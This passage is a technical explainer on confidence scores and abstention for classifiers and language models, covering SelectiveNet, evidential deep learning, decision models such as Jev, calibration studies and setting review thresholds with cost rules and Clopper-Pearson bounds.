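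They trained ResNet-34 networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results of three runs. The table gives the percentage of accepted images that were misclassified. For the three special methods, the first number uses the method's own score and the second uses the MSP.

| Automated share | Ordinary network, MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
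|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14.32 | 13.77 | 13.49 | 13.58 |
| 90% | 8.96 | 9.44 / 7.89 | 8.42 / 8.11 | 8.80 / 8.04 |
| 80% | 4.99 | 6.00 / 4.47 | 5.21 / 4.52 | 5.20 / 4.46 |
| 70% | 2.83 | 3.38 / 2.21 | 3.30 / 2.58 | 2.71 / 2.33 |
| 60% | 1.70 | 1.99 / 1.57 | 2.14 / 1.71 | 1.72 / 1.37 |
| 50% | 1.08 | 1.05 / 0.85 | 1.55 / 1.31 | 1.18 / 0.88 |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) ranked the predictions of SelectiveNet, Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training better than each method's own score in every comparison. At an automated share of 80%, all three methods did worse than an ordinary network with the MSP when they used their own scores, but better when they used the MSP. By interpolation, the ordinary network can automate about 63% of the images with a 2% error budget. Switching from its own score to the MSP raises SelectiveNet's share from 60% to 67%, Deep Gamblers' from 58% to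 63%, and self-adaptive training's from 63% to 67%.

Feng and colleagues conclude that these methods work because they train a better classifier, not because they learn when to abstain. The table supports the second claim more firmly than the first. The special methods were between 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network on all images. With a perfect ranking, that difference would raise the maximum share by less than one point, but SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training raised it by about four points with the MSP. Most of that gain probably came from a better ranking by the softmax itself, which fits the slight improvement that Rabanser and Papernot measured for self-adaptive training.

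The selection scores may be poor because a separate head has its own parameters, which can fail on new cases even when the classifier doesn't. Feng and colleagues found that SelectiveNet's selection head accepted some images on which the classifier was unsure and wrong, and rejected others on which the classifier was confident and right. The head probably also sees too few errors, since it learns from losses on training examples that the classifier mostly gets right.

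SelectiveNet also failed at very low target shares. With a target of 10%, its error rate was 99%, the same as guessing at random among a hundred classes. Feng and colleagues suspect that such a low target let the network ignore most of the training set with little penalty.

The MSP also did better on other datasets. On Food101, self-adaptive training kept the error rate within 2% when accepting up to 50% of images with its own score and up to 60% with the MSP, measured in steps of ten points. CIFAR-10 was an exception. With 70% of images accepted, Deep Gamblers had an error rate of 0.30% with its own score and 0.43% with the MSP, but this difference is only about nine errors among 7,000 accepted images, too few to be strong evidence for either score. The original SelectiveNet results on CIFAR-10 were therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform on harder tasks.

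Feng and colleagues improved self-adaptive training by adding a small multiple of the softmax entropy to the loss, which makes the network more confident in all its predictions. With the MSP as the score and 70% of inputs accepted, the error rate on ImageNet-100 fell from 2.33% to 1.81%. An operator who runs a model with an abstention output can switch to the MSP without retraining, but has to choose a new threshold.

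### Evidential deep learning

Evidential deep learning, unlike the methods above, is designed to separate data uncertainty from model uncertainty, and it needs only one network and one pass per case. The network outputs a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, instead of a single set. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter α_k for each class.

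In the classical version, the network converts each logit into a positive number called evidence, for example by exponentiating it, and adds 1 to get α_k. These parameters sum to α₀. The predicted probability of class k is α_k / α₀, and the vacuity, K / α₀, measures how little evidence there is. With no evidence, every α_k is 1 and the vacuity is 1.

Suppose the network gives two complaints the following outputs for billing, delivery and technical support.

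| | Complaint A | Complaint B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2.40, −0.69, −0.69 | 4.37, 2.20, 2.20 |
| Evidence | 11, 0.5, 0.5 | 79, 9, 9 |
| Dirichlet parameters | 12, 1.5, 1.5 | 80, 10, 10 |
| Predicted probabilities | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 |
| Vacuity | 3/15 = 0.20 | 3/100 = 0.03 |
| Standard deviation of billing's probability | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Both complaints have an estimated 80% chance of belonging to billing. The network's outputs are meant to show that this estimate is fairly precise for B, so the remaining doubt is data uncertainty, but that the network has too little evidence about A for the estimate itself to be reliable. According to *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024), many researchers claim that the approach is state of the art in tasks that depend on model uncertainty, such as detecting unfamiliar inputs.

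### Does the spread measure model uncertainty?

Training data labels each complaint with its department, but not with how uncertain the network should be. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the usual losses can't make up for this missing information. These losses average an ordinary loss over the distribution of probabilities that the network outputs. Suppose that distribution gives equal weight to 0.6 and 0.8 as the probability of billing. If billing is correct, the average −log p loss is 0.367, compared with 0.357 for putting all the weight on 0.7. If billing is wrong, the losses are 1.263 and 1.204. Spreading the weight gives a higher loss in both cases, so the network minimises its loss by expressing complete certainty about the probability, however few examples it has seen.

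Evidential methods usually add a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution, with a weight λ that the engineer chooses. Bengs and colleagues simulated a learner that estimates the bias of a coin, and measured its uncertainty on a scale from 0 to 9.97. After ten tosses of a fair coin, the uncertainty was 0 with λ = 0.00001 and 9.96 with λ = 10. At the larger weights, it fell with more tosses but still depended on λ. It was the same after 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 as after 100 tosses with λ = 1.

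If λ only rescaled the uncertainty of every case in the same way, an operator could ignore the problem, because a threshold needs only the ranking. A result from Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, is more damaging. They worked out what a perfectly trained network would output under a wide class of evidential losses. With class labels and a flat starting distribution, their formula reduces to

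α_k = 1 + ν p_k

where p_k is the true probability of class k and ν is a constant that the engineer sets, equal to 1/λ in several of the methods. The true probabilities add up to one, so α₀ is always K + ν. With three departments and ν = 97, it is 100 for every familiar complaint, whether the training data contained ten similar ones or ten thousand. The vacuity would be 0.03 every time and couldn't rank anything. Complaint A's higher vacuity could then only come from imperfect training or from an input unlike the training data.

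Shen and colleagues argue that evidential methods work as detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which helps explain why they can still be useful in practice. Some versions are explicitly trained for this, using examples of such inputs with the flat distribution as the target. To capture real model uncertainty, Shen and colleagues propose training several networks on random resamples of the data, then training one evidential network to imitate their combined output. Classifying a new case still takes only one pass, but training takes about as much compute as training an ensemble.

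### The softmax classifier as a special case

In *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning*, Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) simplified the training by computing the loss once, at the mean of the Dirichlet distribution, instead of averaging it over the distribution. They proved that for common losses the difference between the two shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/α₀ as evidence grows. For the −log p loss, their proof also requires that the correct class's probability stay away from zero.

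If the evidence is the exponential of the logit and the network doesn't add 1 to it, the Dirichlet mean is exactly the softmax. For the complaint about the express rate, the Dirichlet parameters would be 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, the same exponentials used to compute billing's softmax probability of 0.844. Their sum, 64.7, is the softmax denominator, which the energy score also uses. Every softmax classifier therefore produces a kind of total evidence, although ordinary training doesn't control its level.

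Hayta and colleagues tested whether this total is useful on recordings of 30 spoken command words, with five training runs per method. They ranked predictions by the entropy of the predicted probabilities or by vacuity. For three error budgets, the table gives the percentage of all recordings that the system accepted and classified correctly. "Penalty" is the term that discourages evidence for wrong classes.

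| Network | Ranked by | 1% errors | 0.5% errors | 0.1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | entropy | 96.5 | 94.5 | 88.4 |
| Ordinary softmax | vacuity | 95.5 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Evidential with penalty | entropy | 95.8 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential with penalty | vacuity | 95.7 | 93.6 | 81.6 |
| Evidential without penalty | entropy | 94.8 | 92.4 | 75.6 |
| Evidential without penalty | vacuity | 89.3 | 81.1 | 47.1 |

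Ranking the ordinary network's predictions by entropy worked best at every budget, although its lead at the strictest budget is uncertain because the evidential results varied by several points between runs. Vacuity became competitive only with the penalty, and even then it gave almost the same results as entropy, so it added nothing for an operator who already had the predicted probabilities. The test used one dataset and only familiar words, so vacuity could still help when a system receives inputs that belong to none of its classes.

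## Confidence scores from language models and decision models

A company without labelled complaints can't train any of the classifiers described so far, but it can ask a general language model to choose a department for each complaint from a list. The confidence scores the company can use depend on how much of the model's computation the provider exposes. The table compares four kinds of score.

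| Score | Access needed | Calls per case | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the option tokens | token probabilities from the provider, or open weights | 1 | many, often crowded near 1 |
| Stated percentage | text output | 1 | a few round numbers |
| Agreement among samples | text output | one per sample | at most the number of samples |
| Internal states | open weights and labelled errors | 1 | practically unlimited |

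### Probabilities of the option tokens

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary and applies the softmax. If the prompt labels billing A, delivery B and technical support C and asks for only the letter, the first step gives a probability for each letter. Suppose these are 0.76, 0.10 and 0.04, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other tokens. Dividing each by their sum, 0.90, gives 0.844, 0.111 and 0.044. This equals a softmax over the three letters' logits alone, so the highest value, 0.844, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The operator can also compute the margin or the entropy, or apply a temperature.

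In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) checked how much probability this renormalisation discards. For two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, the option codes received at least 0.93 of the probability on 99% of questions, so the renormalisation discarded little.

Limited access to token probabilities is a bigger obstacle. Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) report in *JEV versus LLMs* that OpenAI returns probabilities for at most the five most likely tokens from its model GPT-6 Luna, and none when the model reasons before answering. Anthropic returns no token probabilities. Five tokens are enough to compute the margin between the top two options, but not the entropy over 77 options.

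According to the *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026), the wording of the labels and the order of the options also bias the probabilities. The report's method corrects for the model's general preference for certain labels and then applies temperature scaling. The label correction differs between options, so it can change their ranking as well as the calibration.

Training a model for chat can make its probabilities overconfident. Denney and DiGiuseppe cite OpenAI's figures for GPT-4, whose expected calibration error (ECE) on a set of exam questions rose from 0.007 to 0.074 after this training. In their own test, models judged which of two political parties was further to the right. 74% of GPT-6 Luna's probabilities were below 0.01 or above 0.99, compared with 16% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

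### Stated percentages and repeated samples

The operator can also prompt the model to write a confidence percentage next to its answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the output. Denney and DiGiuseppe summarise two earlier findings about how well such percentages are calibrated. For four older chat models, stated confidence was often better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples. But newer models that reason before answering often output a confidence above 85% even when their answers are wrong.

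Repeated sampling sends the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of answers that agree as the confidence score. If the model gives billing a probability of 0.844, about eight of ten answers will be billing. The standard error of that share is about 0.11, so the operator pays for ten calls to get a rough estimate of a number that one call could provide. Sampling makes more sense when the provider hides the probabilities, or when the model reasons before answering and each sample can follow a different line of reasoning. Rewording the question for each call adds another source of variation, much as different starting weights do in an ensemble.

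### Internal states

If a model's weights are open, an operator can look inside it for signs of an error. Each layer of a language model adds vectors to a running total, and the final total determines the next token. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) followed part of this total from layer to layer, just before the model answered. The measurements included whether successive additions pointed in the same direction and whether a layer's addition opposed the final result. A logistic regression used these measurements and the MSP to predict whether the answer was wrong. The method is a correctness head like those described earlier, but with geometric measurements among its inputs.

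In tests of nine models on five sets of 10,000 four-option questions, the method had a lower AURC than the MSP in 41 of the 45 combinations. The gains were largest where the MSP ranked answers badly. For Llama 3.3 70B, the AURC fell from 0.303 to 0.101 on a document-summary task, but only from 0.018 to 0.014 on a reading-comprehension one. In the four combinations where the method did worse, its AURC was at most 0.002 higher.

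The method takes one pass per case, but fitting it used 8,000 labelled questions per task. A company with that many labelled complaints could train an ordinary classifier instead, so it should compare the two before building the more complicated system.

### Why a score with few values offers few thresholds

A threshold can't separate two cases with the same score. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) measured how much this limits an operator. Sun, Sun and Geng put yes/no questions from three benchmarks to nine language models, which gave 25 usable combinations of model and benchmark. For each combination, they counted the distinct levels of confidence in the chosen answer. Stated confidence had between 1 and 13 levels, with a median of 6. In the median combination, 58% of the cases shared a single level.

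Suppose a company uses a language model to sort 1,000 complaints and accepts an error rate of at most 2%. The model outputs a confidence of 98% for 120 complaints, with one error, and 95% for another 580, with 14 errors. A threshold of 98% automates 120 complaints with an error rate of 0.8%. The next usable threshold, 95%, automates 700 with 15 errors, a rate of 2.1%. The company can therefore automate only 12% of the complaints, although automating 70% would only just exceed the limit.

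It could accept a random selection of the complaints at 95%. On average, about 338 of them would fit the budget, bringing the total to 458. But random selection adds no information about which complaints are risky, and the gain depends on the numbers. When Sun and colleagues added random noise to stated scores, the automated share stayed the same in 17 of 18 combinations.

Raising the number of decimals requested to three made the score worse at separating "yes" cases from "no" cases in all six combinations tested. For GPT-4o mini on biomedical questions, the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of that separation, fell from 0.936 to 0.580, whereas a random score would give at least 0.62.

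Sun and colleagues got much finer scores by calling the model ten times per case. They wrote ten narrower questions for each task, such as whether two sentences share most of their words, and combined the answers with a logistic regression fitted on labelled cases. The median number of score levels rose from 6 to 228, and the largest group of tied cases shrank from 58% to 3%. However, the new scores gave a better AURC than the stated percentage in only 10 combinations and a worse one in 12. The extra calls helped weak models most. For Llama 3.1 8B, they reduced the AURC on one benchmark from 0.257 to 0.099. Accurate models' stated percentages were coarse but already ranked their answers well, and the regression often made that ranking worse.

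Only two of the nine models exposed token probabilities. Between 65% and 94% of their scores were above 0.99, but the scores still had 24 to 91 distinct values when rounded to four decimals. With a 5% error budget, temperature scaling raised the share of cases that GPT-4o mini could automate from between 0% and 5% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the benchmark. As shown earlier, temperature can't change a two-class ranking. The gain arose because Sun and colleagues tried only 200 evenly spaced thresholds, which were too far apart to separate scores near 1. An exact threshold would have automated the same cases without scaling. An operator should therefore store token probabilities at full precision, preferably as logarithms.

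### Combining several signals

Option probabilities and stated percentages don't contain exactly the same information, so a system can use both. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) tested this on content moderation by asking language models whether a text broke a rule on hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. The models could answer no, yes, "inconclusive" because evidence was missing, or "inconclusive" because the policy didn't cover the case.

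Their method collects the MSP, margin and entropy of the answer tokens, the model's stated confidence, and whether the model chose either inconclusive answer. It then fits a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps its weights small) on about 3,500 labelled judgements to predict whether the model's answer is right.

For GPT-4o mini, using the combined score instead of the margin alone cut the share of cases referred to people from 37% to 16%. The table gives the full comparison on 900 test judgements, 150 of which the model got wrong. The number of errors caught was calculated from the published F1 scores.

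| | Margin alone | Combined signals |
|---|---|---|
| Referred to people | 331 | 148 |
| Errors among the referred cases | 117 | 105 |
| Automated share | 63% | 84% |
| Accepted error rate | 5.8% | 6.0% |

The automated share rose by 20 percentage points at almost the same accepted error rate. A perfect ranking would have allowed an automated share of only about 89%. The error AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935, so the gain came from a better ranking and not just from a different threshold.

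Bachar and colleagues overstate the financial saving. They report that the expected cost fell from $132 to $38, but their formula credits each caught error twice, by leaving it out of the missed errors and then subtracting its cost again. They assume that a review costs 0.64 times as much as a missed error. If each error is counted once, automating everything costs as much as 150 missed errors, compared with 245 when the margin is used to refer cases and 140 when the combined score is used. A referral saves money only if more than 64% of the referred cases are errors. The share was 71% for the combined score and 35% for the margin.

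Other models gained less. GPT-4.1 mini's margin and MSP already ranked its answers well, and its referrals fell only from 29% to 24%. Results were mixed on a second dataset, of short videos in 12 languages, and the error AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 0.75 to 0.68. The researchers had only about 800 training examples for that dataset.

When the researchers removed one group of signals at a time, they found that token probabilities contributed most for most models. Removing the stated confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Asking the model to reason before answering made it more confident and worse calibrated, so the researchers left reasoning out of the reported results.

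The two inconclusive answers also help after referral. If evidence is missing, a moderator can look for it, but a gap in the policy needs a new rule, which may settle many later cases.

### Decision models

Decision models return option probabilities instead of text. The first was TypeSafe's Jev, whose early access began on 15 September 2026, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of the early evidence. By 20 October, Husain and Saha (2026) could also compare models from Perplexity (Decider), Liquid (d1), Cloudflare (Clef) and OpenAI (the Decisions API) in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*. Decider, Clef-flash and another model, Laya, have open weights.

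A request to Jev contains a text, called the state, and one or more questions about it. A "choice" question has up to 255 options, a "score" question has an ordered scale of two to ten described levels, and a "noul" question asks for the probability of yes. Jev answers each question independently.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) explains how such a model can handle options it has never seen. An ordinary classifier has separate weights for each class, whereas a decision model applies one scoring function to every option's description, together with the text and the question, and then takes a softmax over the scores. Laya places a marker before each option, processes the whole input at once, and converts the vector at each marker into that option's logit. TypeSafe hasn't published Jev's architecture or training data, but says it trained Jev with reinforcement learning to give calibrated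 probabilities.

Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, with no charge for output. Deußer and colleagues paid $9.15 for their main test of 346,009 requests, which took 0.36 seconds each on average. Jev isn't always the cheapest choice, since each request must include the description of every option. In Denney and DiGiuseppe's tests, GPT-6 Luna cost less than Jev on six of seven tasks at OpenAI's discounted rate for answers within a day. But Jev was faster, taking 0.09 to 0.27 seconds per decision, compared with 0.75 to 1.04 seconds for Luna.

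As in an ordinary classifier, the softmax covers only the listed options, but here the operator can add an option such as "none of these". On a benchmark with 150 kinds of request, Deußer and colleagues found that such an option caught 77.6% of the requests that fitted none of those kinds. When Jev chose the option, it was right 94.1% of the time.

It can also be useful to let a model answer that information is missing. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared models on judging whether patients met the conditions for joining a trial. On one set of hospital records, Jev identified 56.3% of the cases in which the record didn't contain enough information, while the language model Qwen Flash identified 9.9%. Because Jev missed nearly half of these cases, the option can't replace a threshold.

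### What Jev's confidence value adds

Along with the probabilities, Jev returns a number called confidence. For K options with a highest probability of p_max, it is

confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

The formula gives 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. With three departments and a top probability of 0.844, the confidence is (3 × 0.844 − 1) / 2 = 0.766.

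For a fixed K, the formula only stretches and shifts the top probability, so it ranks cases exactly as the MSP does. With three options, a threshold of 0.90 on the MSP accepts the same cases as a threshold of 0.85 on the confidence. Denney and DiGiuseppe measured a correlation of 0.9997 between the two numbers, and rounding could explain the small difference from 1.

Ranking by confidence can give a different order from ranking by top probability when questions have different numbers of options. A two-option question with a top probability of 0.90 gets a confidence of 0.80, while a 77-option question with a top probability of 0.85 gets 0.848. The 77-option question ranks higher by confidence, although its answer is more likely to be wrong if the probabilities are calibrated. An operator who uses one threshold for several kinds of question should therefore decide whether to apply it to the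 top probability or the confidence.

Another model's "confidence" may be a different quantity. In Laya, it is 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to log K, and the MSP is returned under another name. Jev's formula gives a confidence of 0.40 for probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and also for 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Laya's formula gives 0.39 for the first set and 0.14 for the second. If a company switches from one model to the other and keeps its threshold on the confidence field, it changes the scoring rule as well as the model.

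Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals, which brings back the problem of granularity. Brom tested it on 2,000 voice-assistant commands in each of two languages, with five possible intents for each command. About three quarters of the answers had a probability of exactly 1.00. Temperature scaling can't separate these answers, because the other options have a reported probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity.

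Even the strictest threshold therefore accepts all of them. If 1% of the answers at 1.00 are wrong, a company that tolerates a 2% error rate can automate at least three quarters of its cases. If 2.5% are wrong, that threshold lets through too many errors, and the company needs a second score to choose among the tied cases.

### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer and colleagues tested Jev on 37 public datasets without giving it any examples. On the 22 datasets with choice questions, which produced 279,925 answers, the pooled ECE was 0.028. Three large datasets supplied 63% of those answers, so the pooled figure mostly reflects Jev's calibration on them. The median ECE per dataset was also 0.028, but the mean was 0.061 because a few datasets had much higher ECEs.

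Calibration tended to be worse where accuracy was lower, with a rank correlation of −0.83 between accuracy and ECE. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 datasets. The next table shows its accuracy on four of them, both for all cases and for the half with the highest confidence.

| Dataset | All cases | Most confident half | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (bank customers' requests) | 79.7% | 96.3% | 0.087 |
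| SIB-200 (topics in 205 language varieties) | 81.5% | 98.2% | 0.045 |
| ANLI (whether one text follows from another) | 73.9% | 86.9% | 0.102 |
| Emotion (emotions in short messages) | 58.5% | 73.3% | 0.279 |

The confidence was useful on all four, but a perfect ranking would have put no errors in the top half of any of them. A company that accepted an error rate of up to 2% could automate the top half of the SIB-200 cases. Automating the top half of Banking77 would exceed that limit, with an error rate of 3.7%, and the rate for Emotion would be far above the limit.

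Jev's advantage over option-token probabilities was small when the language model was good. The most confident half of Qwen3.8-27B's answers was 94.5% correct on Banking77 and 88.0% correct on ANLI. Its average ECE over 33 datasets was 0.075, compared with 0.074 for Jev. The smaller Gemma-4-E4B had an average ECE of 0.184, and even the most confident half of its ANLI answers was only 63.2% correct. The quality of the score therefore seems to depend more on the model than on whether it has a special interface.

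Jev's yes/no probabilities behaved differently. They were slightly too low for single questions, but much too high when Deußer and colleagues asked about many labels at once, most of them rare. The average probability of yes was then 0.209, but yes was correct only 4.1% of the time. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, replacing the usual cut-off of 0.5 with cut-offs tuned on labelled examples raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.75. Husain and Saha give an example in which every faulty case scores 0.40 and every sound one 0.10. The default cut-off finds none of the faults, although a cut-off of 0.30 would find them all. This cut-off, which decides between yes and no, is separate from the threshold that decides whether a person reviews the answer.

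*Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about question types. On questions whose true probabilities were known, choice answers were worse calibrated than yes/no answers. Jev tended to give very high probabilities to options whose true probability was 0.5 or more. Most questions in ordinary benchmarks have one clear answer, so this fault would rarely show there. The fault could help explain the poor result on Emotion, whose labels come from hashtags and are noisy.

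Jev's results may also have been better because it had seen the benchmarks during training. On the exam benchmark MMLU, Jev did better on subjects that require calculation than on the others, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness and both open-weight models did worse on those subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw the questions during training. It would not have that advantage when classifying a company's own complaints.

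### Well calibrated in one study and overconfident in another

Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, asked Jev to judge whether a passage was relevant to a search query and compared its probabilities with human assessors' judgements. They used 2,786 query-passage pairs from a 2021 test collection. Of the pairs to which Jev gave a probability above 0.9, only 66% were relevant. The ECE was 0.211, more than seven times the pooled figure from Deußer and colleagues. Jev gave a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to 1,006 pairs and was wrong on 158 of them.

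Both results can be right, because calibration depends on both the model and the data source. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 to two kinds of passage: those that answer the query, which are relevant 98% of the time, and those that only discuss its subject, which are relevant 50% of the time. In a collection with five of the first kind for every one of the second, (5 × 0.98 + 0.50) / 6 = 90% are relevant, so the score is calibrated. In a collection with one of the first kind for every two of the second, only (0.98 + 2 × 0.50) / 3 = 66% are relevant, so the same score is too high.

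Several features of the actual test could produce such a mix. A keyword search had selected the passages, so even irrelevant ones tended to share words with the query. The assessors also counted a passage as irrelevant if it was related to the query but didn't answer it. And the test used score questions, whereas the ECE of 0.028 is for choice questions.

Calibration also varied across the 37 datasets, from an ECE of 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for Emotion. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) found an ECE of 0.099 for judging whether documents supported a claim. The probabilities were too low in the lower part of the scale and too high between 0.92 and 0.98, where many operators would set a threshold.

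Zhuang and colleagues could correct much of the error without changing the ranking. They fitted two numbers, a and b, on 2,257 pairs from 2019 and replaced each probability p with

p′ = σ(a × log(p / (1 − p)) + b)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) and a is positive. Before applying the formula, they replaced probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 with values very close to them. On the 2021 pairs, this reduced Jev's ECE from 0.211 to 0.100. The 27-billion-parameter version of Perplexity's Decider started at almost the same ECE, 0.212, and fell to 0.094. It also separated relevant from irrelevant passages slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.878 compared with 0.861 for Jev.

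The correction worked less well on other kinds of text. With the same a and b, Jev's average ECE rose from 0.175 to 0.206 on four collections that included news articles and papers about COVID-19. Brom found a similar weakness in thresholds: a threshold set on English text usually fell short of its intended accuracy in other languages.

The wording of the question also changes the scale. When Zhuang and colleagues replaced the assessors' detailed instructions with a simpler two-level question, Jev's mean squared error rose from 0.213 to 0.322. After they fitted a and b separately for each wording, the errors were 0.147 and 0.156. The AUROC was nearly the same for both wordings, so the simpler question mainly shifted the probabilities. An operator who rewords a question therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the model and the cases stay the same.

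## Choosing the threshold

An operator can set the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, or from an error budget, which is the highest error rate they will accept. Using costs requires calibrated probabilities, while using an error budget requires only a score that ranks cases well. However, the operator then has to estimate the error rate from a limited number of labelled cases. If they choose the threshold where this estimate just meets the budget, the true error rate will exceed the budget about half the time.

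### Starting from costs

Suppose a misrouted complaint costs the company as much as 20 reviews. If a prediction is right with probability c, automating it costs an average of 20 × (1 − c) reviews, while sending it to a clerk costs one. Automation is cheaper when 1 − c is less than 1/20, so the threshold is 0.95. In general, the operator should automate a case when

c > 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error)

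This is Chow's rule with t equal to the ratio of the two costs. Brom proves that if the confidence score is calibrated, no other rule based on the score alone has a lower expected cost. The formula assumes that clerks catch every error. If they miss some, a review is worth less and the threshold should be lower.

Brom measured the rule's average cost on Portuguese voice-assistant commands, counting each human review as 1, so reviewing everything would cost 1 per command. When an error cost as much as 10 reviews, the threshold was 0.90 and Jev's average cost was 0.25. A threshold fitted to labelled cases reduced this only slightly, to 0.23. The multilingual version of Laya was overconfident, so its average cost at the 0.90 threshold was 0.99, barely less than reviewing everything. Temperature scaling reduced that to 0.79. When an error cost as much as 100 reviews, Laya's average cost was 3.04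 before temperature scaling and 1.28 after it, so reviewing every command would have cost less.

Fitting the threshold to labelled cases instead of using the formula is risky when errors are very harmful, because the fitted threshold then depends on only a handful of errors. For a version of Laya fine-tuned on these commands, with one error counted as 100 reviews, the average loss per command was 0.90 with the fitted threshold and 0.59 with the formula's threshold of 0.99.

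### Starting from an error budget

An operator who can't estimate the cost of an error may still be able to set a maximum error rate for accepted outputs. The threshold is then the lowest one that keeps the error rate within that limit.

A budget limits the average error rate, so it can allow the automation of cases that aren't worth automating. In the earlier example with 840 clear and 160 ambiguous complaints, a 2% budget allowed the company to automate 35 of the ambiguous ones, half of which would go to the wrong department. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, automating those 35 complaints saves 35 reviews but causes 17.5 errors, which cost as much as 350 reviews. The cost rule would send all 35 to a clerk.

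Even a rough estimate of costs helps in setting the budget. In Brom's test, Jev got 53 of 1,000 commands wrong. Sending the least confident 10% to review removed 32 of those errors, about one for every three reviews. Reviewing the next 10% removed about one error for every six reviews and left almost none. If an error costs as much as five reviews, the operator should automate about 90% of the commands.

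### Why the observed error rate misleads

Suppose 500 complaints in the calibration set score above a threshold at which the true error rate is 2%. The expected number of errors is 10, but anything from 7 to 13 is common by chance. A threshold with a true error rate of 2.5% would produce 10 errors or fewer in nearly 30% of samples of that size, and so would appear to meet a 2% budget.

If an operator lowers the threshold until the error rate observed on the calibration set reaches the budget, the true error rate will be close to the budget but over it about half the time. It goes over when the calibration set happens to contain unusually few errors, which leads the operator to lower the threshold too far. Otherwise, the operator stops early and the true rate stays under the budget.

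Brom calls this a heuristic argument, but experiments support it. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested decision models and found that thresholds chosen by observed error rate exceeded the budget in 51.7% of settings, with a mean excess of 1.17 percentage points.

### The Clopper-Pearson bound

The remedy is to compare the budget with an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. The Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934, is the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the number of errors observed. For k errors among n accepted cases, it is the value b that solves

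Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) b^j (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors if the true error rate is b. The operator chooses δ, the acceptable chance that the bound is too low. For example, δ = 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% bound.

With 10 errors in 500 accepted cases, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% upper bound is about 3.4%, so the calibration set doesn't show that the threshold meets a 3% budget. If the true rate were 3%, about 11% of samples this size would still contain 10 errors or fewer. With 500 accepted cases, the bound falls below 3% only if there are at most 8 errors. More labels also help, since 20 errors in 1,000 accepted cases give the same observed rate but a bound of 2.9%.

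Gogulapati (2026) writes the bound in *ShiftGuard* as the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, which most spreadsheets can compute. For the example of 10 errors in 500, the formula is BETA.INV(0.95, 11, 490). Geifman and El-Yaniv note that no tighter bound is possible in this setting, and that simpler formulas give looser ones. Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, gives 7.5% for the same example.

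*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) proves that the Clopper-Pearson bound is never below the observed error rate when δ is at most 0.5. Any threshold that passes with the bound would therefore also pass without it, so using the bound cannot increase the automated share.

The bound also assumes that the accepted cases are independent. If one customer writes several times about the same parcel, the classifier may get all of those messages wrong for the same reason. *ThinkJev* (2026) therefore counts each group of related cases once and scales the number of errors to match. If 600 accepted complaints with 12 errors come from only 300 customers, they count as 300 cases with 6 errors, and the bound rises from 3.2% to 3.9%.

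### The fewest labels that can support a promise

The bound is lowest when there are no errors at all. The equation then becomes (1 − b)^n = δ, so the smallest number of accepted cases that can support a given accuracy is

n = ln δ / ln(accuracy), rounded up

To promise 95% accuracy with 95% confidence, the operator needs at least 59 accepted cases with no errors. Promising 99% accuracy requires 299. With one error, these numbers rise to 93 and 473. They include only accepted cases, so if the threshold accepts half of all complaints, the operator has to label about twice as many.

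In Brom's tests with 250 calibration cases and a target of 99%, none of the rules based on a bound produced a usable threshold for any model. Choosing by the observed rate still produced thresholds, but they missed the target in 50% to 65% of random splits of the data.

Setting a separate threshold for each class multiplies the number of calibration cases needed. Brom's commands fell into 59 predicted classes, with about 17 calibration cases each. With a target of 99%, per-class thresholds based on a bound allowed no automation, and those based on the observed rate missed the target in 34% to 85% of splits.

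### The price of trying many thresholds

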